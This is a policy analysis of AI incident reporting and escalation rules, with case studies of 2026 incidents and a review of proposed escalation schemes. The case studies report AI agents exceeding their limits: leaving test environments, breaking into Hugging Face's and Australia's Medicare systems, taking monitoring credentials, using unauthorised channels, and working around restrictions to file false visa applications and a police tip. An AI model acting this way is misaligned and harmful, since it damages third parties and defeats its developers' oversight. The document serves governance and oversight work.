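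A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An event can therefore come close to a loss of control without coming close to killing anyone. If an agent seized a chemical plant's valves but never opened them, people living nearby would have narrowly escaped harm, but the federal definition would classify the event as a control incident rather than a near miss.

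The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system causes the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The table applies both definitions to some hypothetical events.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment unprompted and breaks into a hospital's network | Yes | Yes |
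| An agent told only to monitor a chemical plant opens a valve | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions and leaks files | No | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | No | Yes |
| A user gets round a model's safeguards and obtains help with a biological weapon | No | Doubtful |

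The event in the last row could kill the most people, but it fits neither definition well because the model did what the user asked and the danger is to people, not computers. Michael's reporting system may cover such cases, since it is meant to include jailbreaks. A council that relied only on the control-incident definition would miss these cases.

"Significant" is undefined, and the agencies leave a common method of scoring severity to future work. Until then, they advise each developer to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores. These will help a company's engineers decide when to alert their managers, but they will be less useful to government officials, because a "level 3" at one company may have little in common with a "level 3" at another.

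### The records behind a report

The guidance also covers what companies should record, which may matter more than the definitions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarises the main requests. Companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report afterwards. They should also strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work. There are channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

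Resistance to tampering is especially important when the developer's logs are the only evidence, because an agent that could edit them could mislead investigators about what it did.

Companies also have to notice an incident before they can record it. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone, recommend outside auditors, and want top executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

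The executives' involvement could also help with notification, because a chief executive who has just been told why a project must stop knows enough to call the government and is senior enough to do so without permission.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

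### Several ways in, and no rule for the last step

News of an AI incident can now reach the federal government by at least four routes.

| Route | What it covers | First recipient | Must companies use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Super Intelligence Force's system | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | Not yet settled in public | The force said so in October, but named no penalty |
| Control-incident guidance | Control incidents and near misses, mainly in training and evaluation | NIST, the NSA and CISA | No |
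| Testing before release | What a new model can do | The NSA and CAISSI | No |
| Cyber reporting law of 2022 | Serious cyber incidents at infrastructure companies | CISA | Yes, once the rule is final |

Having several reporting routes is useful, which is why Britain's Cabinet Office has five. If a developer doesn't report an incident, the victim may still call CISA. But the routes lead to different agencies, and the published material sets no threshold at which any of them must notify the council. Five agencies could each know about part of the same incident and each decide that its part was too minor to report.

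CISA has partly solved this problem for other threats. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November the agency gave its staff internal guidance on what senior officials need to know about major cyber and infrastructure risks, using terms from military and intelligence planning. Military staffs commonly keep a list of facts that a commander must hear immediately, at any hour. A similar list for AI, shared by every agency that receives reports, would be a set of event-type triggers. It would take much less work than a severity scale because nobody would have to agree on how to rank the items.

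### Should companies have to report?

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary reports come from the companies most willing to make them. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications, but officials can't know how many other companies would have done the same. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, the AI companies, the firms that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. Some jurisdictions already had reporting laws at the time, but GovAI concludes that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated.

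Cybersecurity offers a precedent for compulsory reporting. The government relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily until SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline showed how little it knew about them. Congress then passed the 2022 reporting law, which also gives infrastructure companies 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA expected to finish the detailed rule by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A compulsory rule for AI that took as long would arrive in about 2030.

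The case for protecting voluntary reports is that companies will disclose less if they expect their reports to be used against them. A good report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this would be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Without protection, a company will have lawyers go through every line, and the government will get a later and vaguer report.

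A legal duty to report would also be very hard to enforce when only the developer knows about an incident, such as an agent's failed attempt to get out of a test environment. By contrast, a developer that keeps quiet about an agent breaking into a hospital's network risks being caught, because the hospital may notice. For incidents only the developer knows about, protecting developers that report might produce more reports than threatening them with fines.

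American aviation uses both methods. Aircraft operators must notify federal investigators immediately of an accident or of certain listed failures. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

The 2022 cyber law likewise requires companies to report incidents and protects what they report. It largely bars agencies from basing enforcement action solely on what a company told CISA, but the company is still answerable for anything investigators find by other means. AI rules could similarly require reports of successful escapes and break-ins and protect reports of near misses.

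A brief first call needs little legal protection because the developer can give the warning without admitting fault. A law could reasonably require that call within an hour or so of discovering the incident. The full report, which contains the embarrassing details, could come later under stronger protection.

Neither approach helps if a company doesn't know about the incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect it until late September, and the police heard in early October. A rule requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened only the delay between late September and early October.

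### A channel to China

A foreign government could mistake some AI incidents for deliberate attacks, for example if an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese power companies. In September 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). After a summit that month, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

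The two governments have since publicly agreed on little more than general aims. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither remark specifies what would count as an incident or who would decide.

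The most concrete published ideas come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for urgent technical facts about risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, model theft by criminals and misuse by non-state groups. The channel would not be used for attacks attributed to either state, intelligence exchange or arguments about blame.

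They consider the existing lines poorly suited. The defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after the bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and again after US and Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. The people at either end might also not understand a technical message.

They suggest civilian hosts because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political dispute. The State Department, which already runs the American end of a centre for reducing nuclear risks, could lead for the United States, with technical support from the Commerce Department centre now called CAISSI. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Regular messages in quiet periods would keep the channel working.

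Their definition of an AI incident is narrower than the federal one for control incidents. It covers a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". An agent spreading through hospital networks in several countries would probably qualify, but visa applications submitted by a misbehaving test model would not.

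A voluntary channel can carry only what each government knows and is willing to share. Karson and Koh accept that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but argue that they would take too long to mature to be worth waiting for. They also expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, and think the best safeguard is for both sides to see the risk as roughly equal.

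Any incident serious enough for a call to Beijing under Karson and Koh's definition should already have reached the National Security Council. It is less clear when a message from Beijing should reach the Council. Karson and Koh want notifications to go to technical staff without first going up the political chain, which would save time. But those staff would also need a rule for deciding whether a Chinese report of an escaped agent justified waking the National Security Adviser.

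## The AI incidents of 2026 measured against the thresholds

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or misused other organisations' computer systems several times in 2026. None of the three well-documented incidents hurt anyone, so a threshold based on casualties would have missed them all. But ministers or White House officials eventually heard about each one, and enough dates are public to show where the news was delayed.

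### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test computers had no direct internet access, but the models found a way onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning but returned to the goal of finding the solution.

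In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what that team had seen, so OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were using the internet again.

Hugging Face dates the hacking to 9–13 July and counted more than 17,600 hostile actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that the company stopped the attack two days after detecting it, which puts detection at about 11 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind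 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI learned of the breach after the victim did. A security alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents to the breach. It made this public on 21 July, calling the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). That is the first known notice to the White House. No published account appears to show whether or when the National Security Council learned of the breach.

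The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials could, in principle, interfere with the records investigators rely on.

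### Australia's Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government agency Services Australia publishes statistics about it online. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, by the trade magazine Information Age (2026), reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency and failed. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal instead. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was still 18 June in California.)

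OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and spent the following days testing whether the weakness it described was real. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Albanese told the public on 24 September.

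The harm was slight. The portal held non-sensitive statistics, and the agent reached both public and non-public files (Telecompaper, *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*). Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The political effect was larger. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

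### Anthropic's models on government and police websites

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described its Claude models acting on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

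These cases included the visa applications that prompted the White House task force to demand immediate disclosure, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted the tip through a website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

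| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 9–13 July | 19 June | July (police tip) |
| Developer noticed | 19 July | By 12 August | Late September (police tip) |
| First known notice to a government | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, from OpenAI | Early October (police tip) |
| First known notice to ministers or the White House | By 23 July | 19 September | By 9 October (visa applications) |
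| Harm | Stolen credentials, code and some internal data | Access to non-public files | A false tip and false visa applications |

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta note that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so after a newspaper had asked about it.

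### The attack on French blood banks

An attack on several French blood banks could much more obviously have caused deaths. The Associated Press reported in *Cyberattack hits French blood bank site but no blood products were compromised* (ABC News, 2026) that the attackers tried to raise storage temperatures to extreme levels, but French authorities stopped them before any blood products spoiled. Badly stored blood can kill a patient who receives it. Losing a region's stock could also leave hospitals without enough blood for emergencies.

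Nobody has confirmed that AI played a role in the attack, though the attack itself is confirmed. It came shortly after hackers warmed up supermarket freezers in several European countries. On 9 November France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the attacks on commercial refrigeration. Three days later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said of the French supermarkets, "That was a Chinese model." *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quotes the remark, which did not mention blood banks. *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI, Claims It Facilitated Cyberattacks* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that nobody had independently substantiated his claim.

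A commentary in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, objects that the French, American, German and Swedish agencies' notices about the attacks mention no Chinese model. It also cites a British cybersecurity official who said that the attackers used known flaws in old equipment and did not need advanced AI. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Bessent offered no public evidence, and old refrigeration controllers connected directly to the internet are targets that people could attack without AI.

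### Four tests

The table applies four of the existing definitions to these events. "Official" marks a decision or action by a public authority. The other results come from comparing each rule's wording with the reported facts, and a regulator might reach a different conclusion.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU "serious incident" | Federal "control incident" | US cyber severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
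| Hugging Face | Official: below the reporting threshold | Official: inquiry open. On the wording, doubtful | Yes | Level 2 or 3 |
| Medicare portal | No | Probably not | Yes | Level 1, or 2 before officials knew what the agent had reached |
| Anthropic's models | No | No | Probably, if the actions were "significant" | Level 0 or 1, if they count as cyber incidents at all |
| French blood banks | No, on present evidence | No, on present evidence | No, because people directed the attack | At least level 3 |

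The clearest official decision is California's. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not think the Hugging Face breach met SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require kinds of harm that did not occur. The fourth, deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, comes closer, because the agents passed messages through channels OpenAI had not authorised. But someone would have to show that this both deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe more likely. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, would probably have required a report, because no user had asked for the attack.

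State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both texts, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 16 November, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). California considers the breach serious enough to take to court, although its safety law did not require OpenAI to report it to anyone.

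In Europe, OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The investigation doesn't establish that the breach was a serious incident, which the Act's wording leaves doubtful.

The federal definition of a control incident easily fits the first two cases, although it appeared only after all three AI incidents had become known. Nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, and in both cases they got past their developer's limits. But the definition does little to rank the cases, because a false tip that ended up as spam could fall into the same category as the takeover of another company's servers.

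The severity scale ranks them better. It measures effects on American interests, so the Australian and French ratings treat those countries' interests as American. Level 3 was defensible for Hugging Face on 16 July, because an unidentified agent had obtained administrator-level access at a company that supplies models and data to many others, and might have altered what they downloaded. By late August, with no sign of wider damage, level 2 looked more accurate. The blood banks warrant at least level 3, and an official who thought patients were about to receive spoiled blood could have chosen level 5.

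None of the three AI definitions therefore covers the attack most likely to kill people. Even if Bessent is right about a Chinese model, the federal definition would exclude the attack, because the attackers gave the orders. A council's staff would need to hear about such an attack through the ordinary route for cyber incidents, whatever software the attackers used.

### Where the time went

In the Medicare case, news of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI recorded the breach after up to 54 days and emailed Australia at least 29 days later. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

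A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the second of these delays. If the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit had applied to OpenAI and its agent's escape had counted as a loss of control, the company would have had to report by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks before it did. But that report would have gone to the US Commerce Department. Under the American reporting laws and bills, developers report to American authorities, so a foreign government whose computers an agent has entered may still depend on the developer or the US government choosing to inform it.

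OpenAI has since apologised for sharing nothing until it had finished its internal investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The nuclear regulator's one-hour limit leaves much less time to investigate before reporting.

Some of the remaining delay came from where OpenAI sent the email. It sat in a public inbox for a day and a half, compared with the thirty-five minutes that an answering service held up the first call at Three Mile Island. Services Australia's staff then handled it as a report of a software flaw and checked that the flaw existed before telling anyone senior outside the agency, which is normal practice for a tip from a stranger. But the email also disclosed that an American company's AI agent had already used the flaw to read files on a government server, and officials could have passed that on while the technical checks continued.

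Inconspicuous intrusions took the longest to detect. Hugging Face noticed thousands of hostile actions within days, and its records gave investigators a source separate from OpenAI's. Services Australia seems not to have noticed the break-in until OpenAI wrote to it, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to think an AI model had written one of the spam messages they received. A government can therefore expect victims to report large, conspicuous attacks, but only the developer is likely to find small ones.

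Even the developer may have the facts without understanding them. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, the team that saw the unauthorised internet access in late May might have had to tell the company's security managers, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. It is much less certain that a regulator receiving the report would have recognised its significance.

### Do incidents that hurt nobody deserve leaders' attention?

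In September GovAI used the Hugging Face breach to argue for wider reporting. It recommends that policymakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it;
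- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
- make developers plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons across the industry.

Each of the three AI incidents involved testing or internal use, so a rule covering only products sold to the public might have missed them all. Better tracing would also have helped, because Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July, and finding out took another five days.

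The investigation of the breach supports GovAI's third recommendation. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the warning signs in May and the week in which the agents attacked OpenAI's own network. OpenAI covered both in its own account, but it chose what the outside groups would examine. EU rules don't require an independent investigation, as GovAI points out. METR wants companies to log every such incident and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

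There is a reasonable case against telling national leaders about incidents like these. Services Australia had begun repairs before the Prime Minister's office knew, and Albanese could have added little had he heard a week earlier. Most of the rogue attacks reported so far exposed no personal data. Leaders could also receive too many calls to manage. If a thousand agents escaped from test environments over three summer months, which many researchers consider possible, a rule requiring a call for each would produce about eleven calls a day. NORAD's duty officers handled a similar number of alarms only by passing almost none of them to senior officials.

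This objection is weaker against GovAI's recommendations than it might seem, because they concern what regulators and investigators should receive. A regulator can collect a thousand reports and forward only three. The Philadelphia tip belongs among the reports collected, and perhaps in a monthly summary. The Medicare breach was worth a call to a minister within a day or two, mainly because a foreign company's agent had entered a government system and nobody yet knew whether it had entered others.

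The Hugging Face breach warranted a call to the national security adviser on 16 July, when the harm was still modest, because an unidentified agent had just broken into a major technology company and nobody outside its developer could switch it off. Hugging Face had removed the agents from its own systems, but from 13 to 19 July they were moving through OpenAI's network without OpenAI's knowledge. The White House could have telephoned the few companies capable of building such an agent and asked each to check its test computers that day. OpenAI might then have found the agents up to three days sooner.

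## Escalation schemes designed for AI

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed AI-specific rules for deciding which incidents officials should escalate. Its scheme is meant to identify incidents that need a response from several countries, so a national security council would have to adapt it.

They began with 27 features of an incident and kept those that bear on the decision, have some precedent in other fields and can be assessed with early information. They dropped the attacker's intent, partly because officials can rarely establish it at the start.

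### Eight questions

An assessor works through eight questions in order and ends at one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments should mobilise together, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means the incident needs no international response.

1. **AI causation.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If not, discard it. An assessor who is unsure keeps the case provisionally and looks for more evidence.
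2. **Scope.** Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? The scheme proposes no exclusions.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that they are contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down? A yes to any of these means escalate.
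4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess their harm together.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fall into one of ten categories, ranging from physical injury to loss of privacy, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders in a way that is irreversible or that another country must help to contain? If so, escalate. If it is spreading across borders but is reversible and needs no foreign help, send an alert.
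7. **Irreversibility.** Is any of the harm permanent, with consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Would the averted harm have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, send an alert. Otherwise discard the incident.

The immediate triggers come before any question about harm because they cover events where there is little time to intervene, severe harm is likely without action, and no single party knows the full danger. For example, a developer may know only that a user got help with a weapon, and the police only that the user has a laboratory.

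To count as a pattern, incidents must also occur within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical cause such as the same model, 60 days if they share a setting such as companion chatbots, and 90 days if different models behave in the same harmful way.

Under these limits, late reports could cause officials to miss links between incidents. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal on 19 June and began attacking Hugging Face 20 days later, so an official who counted from the break-ins could link them under any of the limits. But OpenAI told Australia about the portal more than seven weeks after it had made the Hugging Face breach public. An official who counted from those disclosures would miss the link under the 30-day limit. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no way to reopen an expired window when new evidence connects older incidents.

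### Measuring what cannot be undone

To rate irreversibility, the assessor considers in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the system to its earlier state, and whether society can recover. Each gets a value *D* between 0 (fully reversible) and 1 (fully irreversible). If the developer can't regain control, the last two values are automatically 1.

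The total loss is then *C* × *N* × *D* + *Cᵣ*, where *C* is the cost for each person or organisation affected, *N* is the number affected, and *Cᵣ* is the cost of reaching a new working state. Suppose an attack costs each of 20 hospitals $2 million, a quarter of the damage is permanent (*D* = 0.25), and new systems cost $5 million in all. The loss is $2 million × 20 × 0.25 + $5 million, or $15 million.

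Officials will seldom know *D* on the first day, so they use the worst value consistent with the early reports and revise it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics. If an action might do permanent damage, it is worth keeping options open until better information arrives. Officials can stand people down if they overrate an incident, but they may lose the chance to contain it if they underrate it.

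The size of *D* doesn't affect the decision, however. Any value above zero is enough if the permanent harm matters to another country.

### What counts as severe

The severity scale describes its five levels in words:

- level 1, negligible: little or no noticeable effect;
- level 2, minor: limited harm that is easy to repair;
- level 3, substantial: significant harm that requires someone to intervene;
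- level 4, severe: serious and possibly lasting harm;
- level 5, catastrophic: widespread and possibly irreversible harm, including deaths, major infrastructure failure or large-scale disruption of society.

These descriptions contain no casualty figures, so two officials could place an accident with five deaths at different levels. The scale builds on work by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds "quantifiable criteria" to it. On a related scale that MIT FutureTech gave to experts, level 5 covers only incidents that cause more than a million deaths or threaten humanity's existence. Because level 5 starts so high, a council would have to rely almost entirely on the threshold for level 4.

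*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model reads incident reports and rates the harm on a scale designed for sorting past incidents. Gomez and colleagues report that the model's severity ratings differed from people's in 20 per cent of cases, which they consider too many for decisions about escalation.

### Adapting the scheme for a national council

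A national council would need to change most of the eight steps. Officials could no longer decide whether to escalate an incident by asking if AI caused it, because a council needs to hear about a possible mass killing whatever the cause. They would instead use the answer to decide whom to call next, such as an AI developer. Excluding military systems would make no sense, because the council includes the defence minister.

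A rule for mass casualties would need a narrower harm test than the international scheme's. Under that scheme, severe harm to privacy or democratic norms is enough to escalate an incident. A council might want to know about such incidents too, but the rule should be based on physical harm and damage to infrastructure that keeps people alive.

The two questions about other countries would need replacements. For spread, officials could ask whether the harm is growing faster than the responsible agency can contain it. Irreversibility is harder to adapt because every death is permanent, so a rule that only removed the reference to other countries would send every fatal accident to the council. Permanent harm would have to count only when the severity level is also high.

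A near miss that could happen only in one developer's system does not trigger an international alert, although Gomez and colleagues accept that it may deserve national follow-up. A government has good reason to follow up if, for example, that system controls half of the country's hospitals.

The outcomes would also change. "Escalate" could mean a phone call to the national security adviser, and "alert" could mean a written note to the council's staff. "Discard" should mean that the report stays with a regulator, which may later receive a report of another incident with the same cause.

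### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried their scheme on ten real or alleged incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual images of real people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread to at least 12 countries |
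| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, including reported deaths | Escalate | Spread and permanent harm |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign using AI | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A Russian-linked network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Could be severe if repeated widely |
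| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause |

All three discarded cases involved killing or an alleged plan to kill. Of the five escalated cases, only the spying on critical infrastructure is obviously connected to a sudden mass-casualty event. The scheme is meant to find incidents that need international co-operation, so this isn't a failure by its own standards. But a council that copied the scheme would be notified of deepfakes and not of a poison plot.

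The scheme proposes no excluded fields, so Gomez and colleagues were also inconsistent when they discarded the military case for being military. They estimate that it would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten, and suggest a "refer out" route to send such cases to another body.

None of the ten incidents, as they happened, set off an immediate trigger, so the exercise provides little evidence about these triggers, which are the part of the scheme that matters most for mass casualties. The sample is also small, and Gomez and colleagues note that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently.

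The Canadian case shows the risk of requiring high confidence before reporting a threat. OpenAI had closed the user's account over violent activity but decided the danger did not meet its internal standard of a credible and imminent risk. A company that applied the same standard to a user's questions about pathogens could fail to report them until an attack was nearly ready.

### The alleged ricin plot

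In November 2025, Indian authorities made arrests in Gujarat and seized chemicals that could be used to prepare ricin. They also had evidence that someone had scouted possible targets. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped.

Gomez and colleagues discarded the ricin case at the first question. But the evidence about AI was incomplete, and their own rule is to keep a case provisionally when that evidence is incomplete or disputed. They seem to recognise the difficulty, because they ask whether assessors need a "hold for investigation" status. They also tested a version in which AI had definitely helped to produce the ricin. It met an immediate trigger, so whether the case received the lowest or the highest outcome depended on one unknown fact.

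There are some reasons to discard the case. Many suspects will have used a chatbot for something, and an AI incident system that kept all their cases would soon fill up with ordinary crime. A doctor may also not have needed help with a poison that has been known for more than a century.

A council concerned with mass casualties still shouldn't accept the result. It ought to hear about a credible poison plot through counter-terrorism channels, whether or not AI was involved. AI involvement matters because a model that helped one plotter may be helping others, and police who have arrested one group would have no reason to look for the others. Officials may also be able to establish it fairly quickly. Gomez and colleagues list the accused's ChatGPT history as missing evidence that Indian investigators and OpenAI would have. A "hold" with a deadline of a day or two would give officials time to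 request such records without keeping every case open indefinitely.

### Four faults in current rules

Comparing their scheme with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, Gomez and colleagues find three faults, and they add a fourth in the shorter *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*:

- Most triggers require confirmed harm, which the developer often can't see.
- The rules assess incidents one at a time, so a harmful pattern may never meet a threshold.
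- Some thresholds are legal phrases that nobody can test quickly. An engineer can't easily tell at midnight whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
- The rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end, whereas some harms continue at a low level among millions of users.

For the last of these, they suggest copying how banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every day and raises an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that required escalation whenever this harm existed would always be triggered, but a rule based on a sudden rise could be useful. The same method might work for attempts to get help with weapons, since a jump in attempts could mean that someone had published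 a way round a model's safeguards.

The requirement for confirmed harm matters most to a security council. Developers see the danger early and have the duty to report it, but only after harm has occurred, which may be visible only to hospitals or the police. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend examining each kind of incident to find out who can observe what and when, and setting the escalation points accordingly.

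### The national security case

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes an incident regime based on "national security cases". *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to write such a case before releasing an advanced system to the public. The case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose a national security risk. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident.

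In one branch of such a case, the developer might claim that its system poses no unacceptable cyber threat. It would support this with a narrower claim, backed by test results, that the system can't help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting.

Suppose that a month after release, a web designer uses the system to break into a water company's network and reports the weakness without altering anything. Nobody is hurt, and the law might treat the break-in as a minor computer offence. Under Ortega's definition it is an incident, because the designer has done something the developer said such a person couldn't do. The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.

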